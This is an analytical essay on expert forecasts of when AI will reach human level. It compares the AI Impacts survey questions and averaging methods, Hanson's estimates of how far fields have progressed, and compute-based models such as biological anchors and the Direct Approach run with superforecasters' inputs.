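The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, and it appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it can't be a fluke of one sample. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes besides respondents misreading the occupations question as one about adoption. They asked people who dated HLMI to suppose that no serious setback would interrupt scientific work, but gave no such instruction to people who dated FAOL. Some respondents may also have assumed that automating an occupation included physical work but automating a task did not.

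The order of the questions may also affect the dates. Before respondents gave a date for FAOL, they considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who has thought about work in general.

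An older survey suggests that this could account for decades. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Respondents thus expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. A question that draws attention to the last few per cent of tasks should then produce a much later date, even if both questions require AI to be able to automate every task.

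That is a sensible reason for the two dates to differ, but it doesn't reconcile them, because "every task" allows no exceptions either. Respondents seem not to have taken the phrase literally. In the same 2023 survey, they put the solution of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, three years after the date for machines that do every task better than people.

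### Averaging people who disagree

The middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI range from 7 to 50 years, so any average has to combine widely differing answers. Averaging the years doesn't work because a small minority gave enormous numbers. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was about 457,000 years, although the median was 50. The analysts instead average probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

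A small example shows what this does. Suppose that for one respondent the chance that HLMI has *not* yet arrived halves every 10 years, and for another it halves every 100 years. If *m* is the halving time, each person's chance of HLMI within *t* years is

p(t) = 1 − 2^(−t ÷ m)

The first respondent's probability reaches 50% after 10 years and the second's after 100. The midpoint of those dates is 55 years, but the mean of the two probabilities reaches 50% after only 26 years, when the first respondent gives 84% and the second 16%. The mean reaches 50% sooner because the first respondent's probability rises much faster in the early years.

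With only two curves, the median probability in any year equals the mean. Adding a third respondent, with a halving time of 50 years, makes the median and mean differ. The median then follows the middle curve, which in this example is always the third respondent's.

| | Reaches 20% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time of 10 years | 3 years | 10 years | 23 years |
| Halving time of 50 years | 16 years | 50 years | 116 years |
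| Halving time of 100 years | 32 years | 100 years | 232 years |
| Mean of the three | 8 years | 34 years | 125 years |
| Median of the three | 16 years | 50 years | 116 years |

The mean forecast reaches low probabilities earlier than the median and high probabilities later. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for every milestone he compared this way. The widely spread answers therefore affect the headline result, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, four years after the survey. A bullish minority, some of whom gave a 50% chance or more within ten years, brought that average forward. The median respondent put a 10% chance 5 years away in one format and 10 years away in the other.

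Neither method is clearly right. The median ignores how extreme the other forecasts are, while the mean barely reflects differences between very small probabilities. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, their mean is 5.5%. If the second expert instead says 0.1%, a tenth as likely, the mean is still about 5%. Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. That method fails on the survey data because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and a single such answer forces the average to 0% or 100%. Adamczewski chose the median but reported very low confidence that it was an improvement.

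Any average of the FAOL forecasts represents few respondents' views. For 2080 and 2100, their curves form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so few people hold a figure of 50% for around that time. This split also explains why the mean FAOL curve in the reanalysis doesn't reach 80% until 2843. If more than a fifth of respondents stay close to zero, the mean can't reach 80%, however certain the others are.

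### A single date from both questions

Adamczewski treated the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) as two wordings of one question and combined the answers. More people had answered about tasks, so he resampled the answers about occupations to give both questions equal weight. He then fitted flexible curves to the answers and took the median. The table compares his result with the published dates, which he recalculated using the original method.

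| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The recalculated FAOL date is 2110, but Grace and colleagues published 2116, which Adamczewski also quotes in his text. He rewrote the analysis code from scratch, which may explain the difference. It matters little, because the average curve rises only two or three percentage points over those six years. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is 63 years using the 2110 date and 69 years using 2116.

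Combining the questions moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski notes that the old and new methods give very similar 50% dates for each question separately, so nearly all of that shift comes from including the answers about occupations. Using the median affects the spread more than the 50% date. The period between a 20% and an 80% chance narrows to 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone under the old method.

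The argument for combining them is partly about how people use the survey. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, of which six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date. Publishing the two separately was supposed to preserve the disagreement, but readers mostly saw the earlier date, HLMI.

Still, 2073 is hard to interpret, because no respondent answered a combined question. Averaging the two questions makes sense if they measure the same belief with different errors. But if people took one to mean most ordinary work and the other to mean the last surviving job, 2073 is a date for neither. Adamczewski would prefer people not to quote a single year, and suggests saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Even that range hides a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the experts gave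 automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%.

### Who takes part

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take the survey. A reader of Grace's forum summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included a similar criticism that the survey may lean towards alarm. Both objections concern the questions about catastrophe more than those about dates, but people who find advanced AI implausible might also be less inclined to spend 15 minutes on the survey.

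AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people is around 10%. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few people gave up when they saw what the questions were about. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts can't make up much of the sample.

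These are good answers to the claim that activists dominated the survey. They are weaker evidence about the dates, because even a modest difference between respondents and nonrespondents could shift them substantially. If nonrespondents would have given HLMI by 2047 an average chance of 40% rather than 50%, the average for everyone AI Impacts contacted would be 41.5%. Judging by the slope of the answers between 20 and 40 years, that average would reach 50% close to a decade after 2047.

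One of the biases that AI Impacts has measured directly affects the dates, but it makes them later rather than earlier. People who did their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Correcting for this would make the average date only slightly earlier. Even if half of the people invited had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of respondents, and restoring the missing eight percentage points would make the average date about a year earlier.

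A higher response rate would not correct selection that happens before invitations go out. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field, presumably because pessimists are less likely to make a career in it. The conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues supports the general point, since people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences. AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting authors from large general venues, but the date still depends on who counts as an expert.

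### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Building AI systems is a different skill from predicting when they will reach a given level of capability. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack general forecasting ability and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress, such as funding or regulation.

The answers give some reason to suspect that researchers overestimate how hard their own work is to automate. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56. They may have reasoned that somebody must build the machines that replace everyone else. But people also naturally see the difficulties of their own job more clearly than those of other people's, and AI agents can now finish programming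 tasks that take a person a week.

Respondents also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed with their colleagues. Among 671 people asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot", even though many of the answers were decades apart. Many respondents may never have had to defend a date to someone with a very different view.

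In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace defends asking researchers on the grounds that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to hurry a technology along or regulate it is already relying on a guess about how the technology will develop. When no trustworthy quantitative model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Grace adds that the answers are rough estimates, and that the right response is often a more careful study.

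This supports using the survey as evidence, but not planning around a particular year. The survey shows that AI researchers did not agree that HLMI was safely remote. In both formats, the median respondent gave it at least a 10% chance within ten years, which contradicts the claim that people in the field regard it as science fiction. That conclusion holds under every format and averaging method described here, but whether the predicted date is 2047 or 2073 depends on which are used.

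### Changes from one survey to the next

Comparing surveys over time avoids some of these difficulties. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so any bias that stays the same across surveys will largely cancel out in a comparison of their dates.

The predicted date for HLMI hardly moved at first. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted at two conferences. Their answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, and those of the 738 people who responded in 2022 gave the same chance by 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a separate survey from late 2019 that also gave 2060. The same team resurveyed a small group from the 2016 survey and found that their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

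Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that interval. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Question format can't explain the change either, because even the format that produces later dates gave an estimate of 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats together in 2022.

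Expectations for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Most of those tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the expected wait for HLMI fell by more than a third. Researchers seem to have changed their minds more about the general direction of AI than about which specific tasks it would soon be able to do.

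The forecast date for FAOL has been more erratic. In the 2016 survey it was 2138, 122 years away. It moved to 2164 in 2022 and back to 2116 in 2023. Grace and colleagues tested this 48-year change among the respondents who gave years and found it statistically significant. But where the average curve is nearly flat, a small change in opinion moves the date by decades.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. But Todd reports that the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, moved later, from 2050 in the 2023 survey to about 2054. The four-year difference may be noise, because each task question drew only about 250 answers in 2023. AI solved problems of this kind in 2026,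 less than two years after the researchers answered.

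## Asking researchers how far the field has come

A survey can ask researchers what progress they have already seen, instead of asking them to predict a date. The economist Robin Hanson did this in *AI Progress Estimate* in 2012. He asked people who had worked in a branch of AI for about twenty years how far their branch had come in that time, compared with how far it had to go to reach human ability.

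Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and he gave his own answer first. The work he knew best, on probability, had covered perhaps 5–10% of the distance in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the same conference roughly agreed. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and keeps going at the same pace, the whole distance takes *T* ÷ *f* years, so

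years left = T ÷ f − T

With *T* = 20, an answer of 10% implies 180 more years and an answer of 5% implies 380. Hanson concluded more loosely that at least a century remained, and maybe a great many centuries.

### Why the past might be easier to judge

Hanson explained his preference in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He argued that when people think about something distant and abstract, such as AI in general, they tend to trust simple theories and overlook messy details. A researcher who has spent twenty years on hard problems in one area knows which remain unsolved, and Hanson called that knowledge "a more reliable basis for projection". He also said that people answer direct questions about AI inconsistently, giving much later dates when asked about jobs than when asked about tasks.

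Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, compared the two questions to two ways of planning a project. People usually expect to finish their own projects much earlier than they do, and they predict better when they look at how long similar projects took. Grace also listed explanations that would make Hanson's low figures less reliable. Hanson collected them in conversation and they agreed with his own view, so he may have influenced the people he asked. The fraction may also be so hard to estimate that the answers mean nothing.

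Direct answers are inconsistent, which is a good reason to distrust them, but that doesn't show that anyone can judge what fraction of the way the field has come. Hanson also limited his own argument, saying that the past is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay broadly similar.

### If the pace grows

The result depends heavily on the formula's assumption of a constant pace. Suppose instead that the pace has doubled every ten years throughout the researcher's career and continues to do so. If the field covers one unit of distance in the first decade, it covers two in the second, so a researcher who reports 10% after twenty years has seen three of the 30 units needed. The third, fourth and fifth decades add 4, 8 and 16 units, bringing the distance covered to 31. The field therefore reaches human level just before the fifty-year mark, about 30 years from now instead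 of 180.

For other values, let the pace start at *v* and double every *D* years. The distance covered after *t* years is the integral of the pace:

distance(t) = (v × D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t ÷ D) − 1)

The fraction *f* is the distance covered after *T* years divided by the distance covered when the field reaches human level. The starting pace cancels out, and solving for the time left gives

years left = D × log₂(1 + (2^(T ÷ D) − 1) ÷ f) − T

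With *T* = 20, *D* = 10 and *f* = 0.1, this is 10 × log₂(31) − 20, or 29.5 years. If the pace had been constant until today and then began to double every ten years, the wait would be about 38 years.

The table applies both formulas to five answers that Hanson collected between 2012 and 2017, as listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

| Branch of AI | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Years left if the pace doubles every ten years |
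|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 20% | 80 | 20 |
| Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | 30 |
| Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 | 39 |
| Computer-assisted training | under 1% | over 1,980 | over 62 |
| Explanations that people can understand | under 0.5% | over 3,980 | over 72 |

The first and last answers imply dates nearly four thousand years apart if progress continues at a constant pace. If progress accelerates, the dates are about fifty years apart, because they then depend on the logarithm of the fraction.

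Much slower acceleration also has a large effect. If the pace doubles only every twenty years, an answer of 10% leaves 49 years. The second decade of a researcher's career would then have brought roughly 40% more progress than the first, which is easy to miss when progress has no agreed unit. Grace suggested that people may also think of steady exponential growth as normal and not call it acceleration.

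Hanson expected steady progress because, he argued, innovation consists mostly of many small advances, and citations to research papers follow much the same pattern in every field, with no sign that AI depends on a few giant leaps. This is a reason to doubt sudden jumps, but not exponential growth, which has no jumps either. A field can advance exponentially in thousands of small steps and still arrive in 30 years rather than 180.

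### What the two surveys found

Hanson kept asking until 2017 and gathered answers from about 15 experts. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), Asya Bergal applied the constant-pace formula to these answers and found a median of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces exactly this figure, since the formula gives 380 years from 2012 and eight had passed by 2020. Of the nine experts who commented on the pace, four thought it was rising, three steady and two falling.

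AI Impacts put the same kind of question to some of the machine-learning researchers in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents answered for the research area they had worked in longest, and the end point was software with "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". Bergal used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out respondents who thought their area had already reached that level.

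| Respondents in the 2016 survey | Number | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in their area | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

The 2016 survey's overall result is about a tenth of Hanson's, and experience seems to explain part of the difference. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a median career of six years for the 2016 respondents. The median among 2016 respondents with twenty years or more is much closer to Hanson's, but there were only eight of them, too few to say how close.

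Bergal offered two explanations for the effect of experience. Most of the progress may have been recent, so that people who joined long ago average it with many slow years, or newcomers may overrate what they have just seen. The survey gives the first explanation some support, since 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 10% said the first half. But it probably doesn't explain the whole effect. If the pace doubles every five years and everyone agrees about the distance left, a person with twenty years of experience should estimate a wait about twice as long as a person with five. In the survey, the most experienced group's wait was about five times that of the least experienced. Either progress was speeding up extremely fast, or the two groups also disagreed about how far there was to go.

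However, seniority, measured from the start of a researcher's PhD, did not predict their direct forecast of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. This fits Hanson's view that judging past progress and forecasting a date draw on different kinds of thinking. It also means that anyone who favors the long estimates has to trust veteran researchers' accounts of past progress over the dates they forecast.

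For the sample as a whole, the past-progress estimate exactly matched one of the direct forecasts. Respondents asked in 2016 how many years until HLMI had a 50% chance gave a median of 40, which is 36 years from 2020. This match deserves little weight, because it holds only when newcomers and veterans are pooled and only for that wording of the question. Respondents who instead gave a probability for HLMI within 40 years put it at only 30%, and the estimate from the question about occupations was 90 years.

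AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked the question again, unchanged. Repeating it is one way to test whether the pace of progress is constant. If it is, and the 2016 answers were right, the median wait should shrink by one year every year, from 40 years in 2016 to 33 in 2023. A faster fall would suggest acceleration, but only if the later respondents were about as experienced as the earlier ones, which is uncertain. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and a sample with too few experienced researchers will tend to give shorter waits.

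### The objection from computing power

Critics of the 372-year estimate have tried to show that it leads to an absurd conclusion. They begin by noting that the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years before 2012. Anyone who extends the pace of progress from those years also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that computing power, the main input to that progress, will keep growing at the same rate.

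They then work out what 372 more years of such growth would mean. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, so after 372 years computing would be 10⁴⁸ times cheaper. Economic growth of 3.5% a year would multiply the money available by about 10⁵. Together, these would allow a single training run 10⁵³ times larger than GPT-3's. GPT-3, then a leading model, took about 10²³ operations to train, so the final run would use about 10⁷⁶.

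All the energy that has ever reached the Earth could not have powered that much computation, under a known physical limit on most kinds of computing. Evolution produced human intelligence with that energy, so human-level intelligence can't require that much computation. The critics conclude that the steady extrapolation must be wrong, and that progress as researchers perceive it will speed up as computing power grows.

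Compound interest shows how a fraction can mislead in this way. A dollar that grows by 10% a year takes 217 years to become a billion dollars, but only 24 more to become ten billion. After 217 years, the account holds a tenth of the ten-billion-dollar target, but it is 90% of the way there on a logarithmic scale. An investor who used that tenth to calculate an average pace would expect to wait almost two thousand more years.

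The objection is strong against the 372-year estimate but weaker against shorter ones. For the 142 years implied by the most experienced respondents in 2016, the critics' calculation gives 10⁴³ operations, which they considered extremely high but more arguable. For 36 years, the same growth rates give around 10²⁸, which is not absurd.

One could reply that computing power may not be the bottleneck. Perhaps nobody would know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited hardware, and its arrival depends on how quickly people find ideas. The enormous training run would then be irrelevant, because the field would have enough hardware long before it had the ideas.

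However, researchers in 2016 considered hardware important. AI Impacts asked 64 of them to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen only fivefold over a decade instead of twentyfold, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The median respondent thought AI would then have made 50% less progress. The estimate was also 50% for halving progress in algorithms, a question answered by 59 people, but only 30% for halving the number of researchers. These are rough guesses about a single decade, but they suggest that both ideas and hardware limited progress.

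The reply also raises a problem for Hanson. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a commentary on his book *The Age of Em*, notes that he attributed better algorithms largely to better hardware. The commentary puts the chance that he is right below 50%. But if he is right, ideas don't arrive independently of hardware, and waiting centuries for them again implies impossible quantities of hardware.

### Which branch to measure, and how far away the end is

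Both surveys' headline figures use the median branch of AI, as if human-level AI arrives when half the branches have reached human ability. Hanson thought this was generous, because a broadly capable AI probably needs most of them. According to the 2016 commentary, the median is a sensible measure if a branch is a set of tasks, such as vision or language, though the slower branches may matter even more. If a branch is a method, one good method can make the others obsolete, as neural networks already seemed to have done to genetic algorithms by 2016, and the median then includes many obsolete methods.

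To guard against the opposite error, Hanson asked about each branch as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight it is easy to redraw the boundaries around whatever has succeeded. This prevents that bias, but it also keeps giving weight to approaches that researchers have sensibly abandoned. Since 2012, large language models have taken over translation, question answering and much of programming with one general method. That makes the median branch of 2012 a poor guide to when AI as a whole will arrive.

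In the 2016 answers, people who named a narrow area, such as robotics, implied a median of 44 years to human level, while people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied 32. This is also odd, because the whole field shouldn't reach human level before its parts do.

Each fraction also depends on an end point that no one has observed. A researcher can list what has improved since 1992, but has to guess how much work remains before systems match a person. When the fraction is small, that guess determines the forecast. At a constant pace, 1% in twenty years leaves 1,980 years and 2% leaves 980, and no one could defend choosing one over the other. The difference between 40% and 41% is about one year. The method is therefore least precise for slow fields, which produce its longest estimates.

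Human ability also varies by task and by person. Two of Hanson's experts said that constraint satisfaction, the search for solutions that meet a list of conditions, had passed human level twenty years before. The computer scientist Peter Norvig told him that search systems far surpassed people at finding relevant pages, while deeper question answering still had a long way to go. The gap between a weak human performance and an excellent one may also be small compared with the distance covered before it. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that in many domains AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years. Such a field could be at 10% for decades and then cover most of the rest within one researcher's career.

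### The long estimates after 2025 and 2026

Some of the answers are now old enough to check by extending the pace they implied. In 2013 Claire Cardie told Hanson that natural language processing had come 20% of the way in twenty years. At that pace it would now be at 33%. Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% for language would put it at 15% now, and Melanie Mitchell's 2012 estimate of 5% for analogical reasoning would have grown to 8.5%.

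None of these figures is believable now. AI agents finish week-long programming tasks from instructions in ordinary language, and AI has solved long-standing mathematical problems. For analogies, the signs came earlier. About ten years after Mitchell's answer, a critic gave an OpenAI model ten letter-string puzzles of the kind her field had studied, and it got nine right. The experts may still have described the previous twenty years accurately. Kautz mentioned a noticeable acceleration in the last five of those years, which the constant-pace formula leaves out.

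Hanson could answer that conditions changed, and that his method applies only if they don't. But in the 2019 interview, seven years after his first survey answers, he still saw the AI boom as similar to earlier ones. A forecaster who uses the method has to know whether the old conditions still hold, and the answers about past progress are little help in judging that.

The slowest branches are harder to judge. In 2014 Aaron Dollar estimated progress in robotic grasping at under 1% in twenty years, though he saw it speeding up, and AI's success with language and mathematics doesn't prove him wrong. HLMI includes physical work, so a forecaster could still expect a long wait for robots, but that claim would be much narrower than the original one about AI in general. For software, AI forecasters now think in terms of years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median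 expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028.

The shorter estimates have held up better. The 36 years estimated in the 2016 survey would end in 2056, and the 24 years estimated by its newer researchers would end in 2044, close to the 2047 that researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. Both dates are probably too late if the acceleration that most respondents reported has continued.

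Hanson later based his forecast on AI's share of what the world pays for work. When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were recent, he gave a median of roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years", because that share was tiny and rising very slowly. Economists can measure the share without asking anyone to imagine the end point. But customers pay for AI only once it is reliable and cheap enough to use, so its share could stay small until shortly before AI matches people, or even for some time afterwards.

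## Compute models fed with trends or with forecasters' estimates

Other forecasters start with computing power, which was an objection to Hanson's longest estimates. They estimate how much computation would be enough to train an advanced AI, then predict when somebody could afford it.

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind, "biological anchors", in 2020 at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI published another, the Direct Approach, in 2023. Both models estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their forecasts are now out of date, but the models allow an unusually clean comparison, because an analyst can run the same model with two sets of growth rates and know that any change in the date comes from the inputs.

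### From a required amount to a date

These models count computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The first step is to estimate *R*, the FLOP needed to train TAI with the algorithms of some base year. The forecaster then projects three quantities: *S*, the dollars spent on the largest training run; *P*, the FLOP that a dollar buys; and *A*, how many times less computation the latest algorithms need than those of the base year. *S* × *P* is the physical compute of the largest run, and multiplying by *A* gives its effective compute. TAI becomes possible in the first year when

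A × S × P > R

Forecasters usually work in orders of magnitude (powers of ten), which turns the multiplication into addition. If the three quantities grow steadily by *g* orders of magnitude a year and the largest run today uses *C* FLOP, then

years left = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C) ÷ (g_spending + g_hardware + g_algorithms)

Suppose that TAI requires 10³³ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost about $60 million. A dollar then bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the run used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 7.6 orders of magnitude below the requirement. One column of the table uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's original ranges for spending and algorithms, and the other uses the midpoints of the ranges that a group of superforecasters gave in 2022. In both columns, the price of computing halves every two and a half years.

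| Growth in orders of magnitude a year | Epoch AI's trends | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.211 (63% a year) | 0.036 (9% a year) |
| Hardware | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Algorithms | 0.430 | 0.145 |
| Total | 0.761 | 0.301 |
| Years left | 10 (2033) | 25 (2048) |

The real models add uncertainty and limits. Epoch AI ran its model many times, drawing each input from a range, and took the probability of TAI by a given year to be the share of runs that had reached the threshold by then. Growth in spending slowed as the cost of a training run approached a maximum share of the world economy, between about 0.01% and 1.5%, and algorithmic progress was also capped. Neither model let AI speed up growth in its own inputs. Tom Davidson added that feedback in 2022 to model takeoff.

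### How much computation is enough

Cotra based estimates of the requirement on several biological anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another was all the computation evolution performed to produce the brain. Others used the number of parameters in the brain or the genome to set the model's size. For these, Cotra also had to guess how much processing a model must do before it gets feedback on its performance. The estimates ran from 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor, and Cotra weighted them into one distribution. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, crossing that range would take about eighty years.

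The Direct Approach starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to real training runs that predicts how well a language model will predict text:

L = E + 306 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a piece of a word). *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *E* is the part of the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The difference *L* − *E* measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. If this difference halves, the judge must read twice as much text to be equally sure.

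Epoch AI then chose the length of text over which an AI would have to fool people. It used the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, with a range of 2,000 to 222,000, reasoning that an AI whose papers pass for real ones could probably do transformative research. Epoch AI's staff also estimated how many times slower human judges are than ideal ones. Their median was 53, and they called this factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model. With these middle values and a judge who requires odds of 20 to 1, the formula gives roughly the 10³³ FLOP in the example above.

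The computation required is extremely sensitive to the length of the text. If a developer splits the computation in the best way between a bigger model and more data, the requirement is proportional to the length raised to the power of 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, or about 6.5. Doubling the length multiplies the computation by about 90, and going from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens raises it by 13 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI regarded the result as a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less computation than imitating people's writing. In July 2023 it began to shrink the estimates towards 10²⁵, so that 10³² became 10³⁰.

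So even a compute model that uses only measured growth rates depends on someone's judgement about how much compute is enough. Cotra's range is wider, but her biological anchors don't depend on how well a person can tell a machine's writing from a human's.

### The same models with forecasters' inputs

The alternative inputs come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks made forecasts alone and in teams, with incentives for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The questions included the cost of the largest AI experiment, the price of processors, and the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Each of these covered two or three dates up to 2030 or 2050.

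In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the institute, Hadshar converted the answers into inputs for Cotra's model. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters had answered each of the three questions.

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
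| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Hadshar repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach, changing the inputs for spending and algorithms. The next table gives both models' results. The medians in Cotra's rows take into account more than the model's raw output.

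| Model and inputs | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, Cotra's inputs | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Biological anchors, superforecasters' inputs | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI's inputs | 70% | 80% | 2036 |
| Direct Approach, experts' inputs | 49% | 74% | 2052 |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs | 38% | 66% | 2065 |

Switching to the superforecasters' inputs delayed TAI by about 40 years in one model and 29 in the other. Switching models while keeping the superforecasters' inputs moved the date by 25 years. The inputs mattered somewhat more than the requirement in this comparison, although the requirement has far less evidence behind it. The superforecasters were also very uncertain. Their most aggressive inputs put Cotra's median at about 2065, and their most conservative put it after 2100.

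Growth in spending caused more of the difference than any other input in both models. Cotra worked backwards from what companies could pay if they had a reason to build a transformative model, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Many of the tournament's forecasters instead multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. At a doubling time of 8.4 years, $35 million in 2024 grows to only about $300 million in 2050. Some teams argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that a shortage of text would discourage bigger models, or that researchers had merely been showing off. Others expected strong competition between rich companies to push spending up.

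The forecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, partly because they extended a trend, so their estimates mix judgement with extrapolation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition system of 2012, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. One team reckoned that at the same pace the gain would reach 382-fold by the end of 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. Others doubted that such a fast rate could last or that anyone would keep working on efficiency for an old test.

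The questions forecasters answered also differed from the model inputs they stood in for. Forecasters estimated a processor's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Progress on ImageNet may be easier than progress towards TAI, so Hadshar tried a slower rate of algorithmic progress than the forecasters estimated, and the dates hardly changed.

### Inputs that events soon overtook

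By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of current hardware and spending already exceeded the superforecasters' medians for the end of 2024. Computation per dollar was above their 90% range, and the largest training run cost about $60 million, compared with their median of $35 million. Some teams had relied on old price data and predicted future prices above current ones. Cotra's estimate of computation per dollar was also too low, though closer, while the forecast of a $1 billion training run still looked far too high.

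Today's training runs test both forecasts over a longer period. According to Our World in Data, the highest public estimate of training compute is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest run of 2024, with growth of 29% a year. At that rate, the largest run would match GPT-6 Astra around 2038. Cotra's inputs imply 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025, about four times what GPT-6 Astra used a year later. The superforecasters' estimate was too low and Cotra's was too high, but the superforecasters were further off.

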